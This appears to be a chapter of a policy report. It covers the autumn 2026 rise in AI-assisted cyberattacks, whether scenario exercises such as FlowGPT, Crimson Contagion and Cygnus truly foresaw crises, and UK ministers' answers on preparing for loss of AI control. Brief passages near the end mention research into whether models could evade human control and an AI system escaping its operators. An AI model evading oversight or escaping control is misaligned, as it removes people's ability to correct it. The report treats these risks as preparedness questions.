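In November 2026 the NCSC reported a significant rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents. Attackers had combined software meant for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models, or with access to AI models bought from illegal resellers. *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that some services went down and attackers breached some systems. The NCSC said that attackers could now look for weaknesses more quickly, cheaply and persistently, though the weaknesses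 they exploited weren't new.

UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* gives the example of easily guessed passwords and adds that attackers can now find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years. CyberScoop reported that the centre believes good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

Its annual review, which covers the year before the rise, supports this. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through one of four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026).

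The attacks resemble the second turn of the FlowGPT scenario, in which criminals can switch to an open-weight model. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open models.

There are also important differences:

| | FlowGPT, turn 2 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | One company released a powerful open model | Attackers combined cheap models with freely available tools |
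| How good the open model had to be | As good as the leading model | Good enough to find old weaknesses |
| Leverage over AI companies | Little, because criminals could switch | Some, because resold access still runs through a provider |
| Most useful response | In dispute among the players | Basic security, in the NCSC's view |

The last row matters most for a response plan. European officials worried about when to restrict a model, but restricting one would have done little about weak passwords. Their request for stronger cyber defences looks more sensible after the autumn attacks, even though the scenario had led them towards it.

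The NCSC's view has limits. Promoting good security practice is part of its job, and it can count only the attacks it hears about. "Nearly all" also refers to the number of attacks, and the few that remain could do most of the damage. *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News, reports that the centre expects AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, although it thinks AI is more likely to scale up existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities.

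### Why a match is weak evidence of foresight

RAND published the FlowGPT findings on 1 July 2026, two months before the rise began. The timing is weak evidence that the designers foresaw the rise, because they could have got the idea from an ordinary forecast. In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers to exploit known vulnerabilities and increase the volume of attacks. That forecast was closer to what happened than the exercise was.

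The number of scenarios also makes some matches likely. Suppose that organisers around the world write 20 different AI scenarios, and that each has a 10 percent chance of resembling a real event within two years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them seems to come true is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

So there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 exercises would seem to have predicted a real crisis, even if none of the designers had any special insight. Journalists would write about that exercise and probably never look at the others.

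How much a match should impress anyone depends on this ratio:

probability of a match if the designers have foresight / probability of a match if they don't

For a scenario in which criminals use AI for cyberattacks, both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is too, and the match provides almost no evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if the designers had specified in advance that the attackers would use cheap models, old weaknesses and resold accounts, and that the rise would start in the autumn.

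The same reasoning applies to Crimson Contagion. HuffPost called its similarities to Covid-19 "eerie", and in both cases travellers carried a new respiratory virus out of China. But the designers chose a type of bird flu that doctors had first found in people in China, so they had an ordinary reason to start the outbreak there. Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, which belongs to a different family of viruses.

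Scenarios that don't come true rarely get as much attention as those that do. RAND set its Robot Insurgency scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, and no rogue robots attacked Los Angeles in that period. RAND wrote the scenario to provoke discussion, so this isn't really a failed prediction. But organisers who excuse their misses for that reason can't also count their matches as successes. Hindsight bias makes the problem worse, because it is easy to remember a detail that came true as the point of the whole exercise.

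The US National Academies note that the United States has no standard method for conducting after-action reviews or recording their findings, and that worries about liability discourage candid reviews. Without a common format, it is hard to collect past warnings from these reviews and count how many proved correct.

A fairer test would ignore the plot and score the weaknesses that players found. Hallett lists six things that the UK should have built before Covid-19:

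- testing and contact tracing that could expand quickly
- a workable system of isolation
- effective border controls
- spare capacity in health and social care
- stocks of protective equipment and a way to distribute them
- protection for vulnerable people

By a rough count, Cygnus, an exercise with 950 participants, produced clear warnings about two of the six items on the inquiry's list, care capacity and protective equipment. This count understates how well the exercise did, because the inquiry drew up its list after the pandemic and Cygnus was never meant to cover borders or isolation. It also overstates what the exercise revealed, because many people already knew that the health service was full every winter. A complete score would subtract what officials knew beforehand and include the warnings that turned out not to matter, which nobody seems to have counted.

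Still, the finding about social care was correct in 2016, regardless of whether a pandemic followed. An exercise can reveal existing weaknesses even if it poorly predicts the next crisis. Officials can check for those weaknesses without waiting for a disaster, often just by asking who is responsible.

### What ministers say about loss of control

In February 2026 the British government received two written parliamentary questions of this kind. One asked whether the next National Risk Register, the public list of the most serious risks to the country, would include scenarios where people lose control of AI. Answering for the Cabinet Office in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) didn't commit to including them. He replied that the 2025 register mentions AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register, kept by the science department, includes loss of control.

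The other question was what mechanisms coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a minister in the science department, described AISI's research into whether models could evade human control, and a project that will distribute up to £27 million for alignment research. He said the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. He didn't name a coordinating body, a plan or an exercise.

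Research may well prevent an incident, but it doesn't determine who would be in charge during one. A short written answer doesn't prove that no mechanism exists, and some plans may be secret. But the question was direct, and naming a responsible committee would have been little help to an attacker.

The "chronic" label also affects what local planners can rehearse. Planners work from the reasonable worst-case scenario that the Cabinet Office prepares for each risk in the national register. The Cabinet Office uses "chronic" for challenges that gradually undermine the economy, security or way of life. An AI system that escaped its operators could cause an emergency within hours, but local planners would have no official worst case for it.

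The Cabinet Office published a new register in July 2026, with changes on digital failures, damage to data infrastructure and cyberattacks. Its summary of the main changes doesn't include loss of control. The accompanying progress report discusses AI mainly in terms of jobs, deepfakes and social trust.

Legal powers are another gap. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Whittaker's summary of its report in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the centre wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. It also wants regular tests of the country's readiness that include leading AI companies. Without the legal powers, the science department could end up like HHS in Crimson Contagion, leading a response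 that depends on organisations it can't instruct.

The Cabinet Office has promised independent panels to examine how ready the government is for the most serious kinds of emergency, and ran a pilot in December 2025. Loss of control of AI would be a good subject for one of them. A similar panel in 2019 could have been useful without predicting a coronavirus, for example by asking the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board when it had last met.
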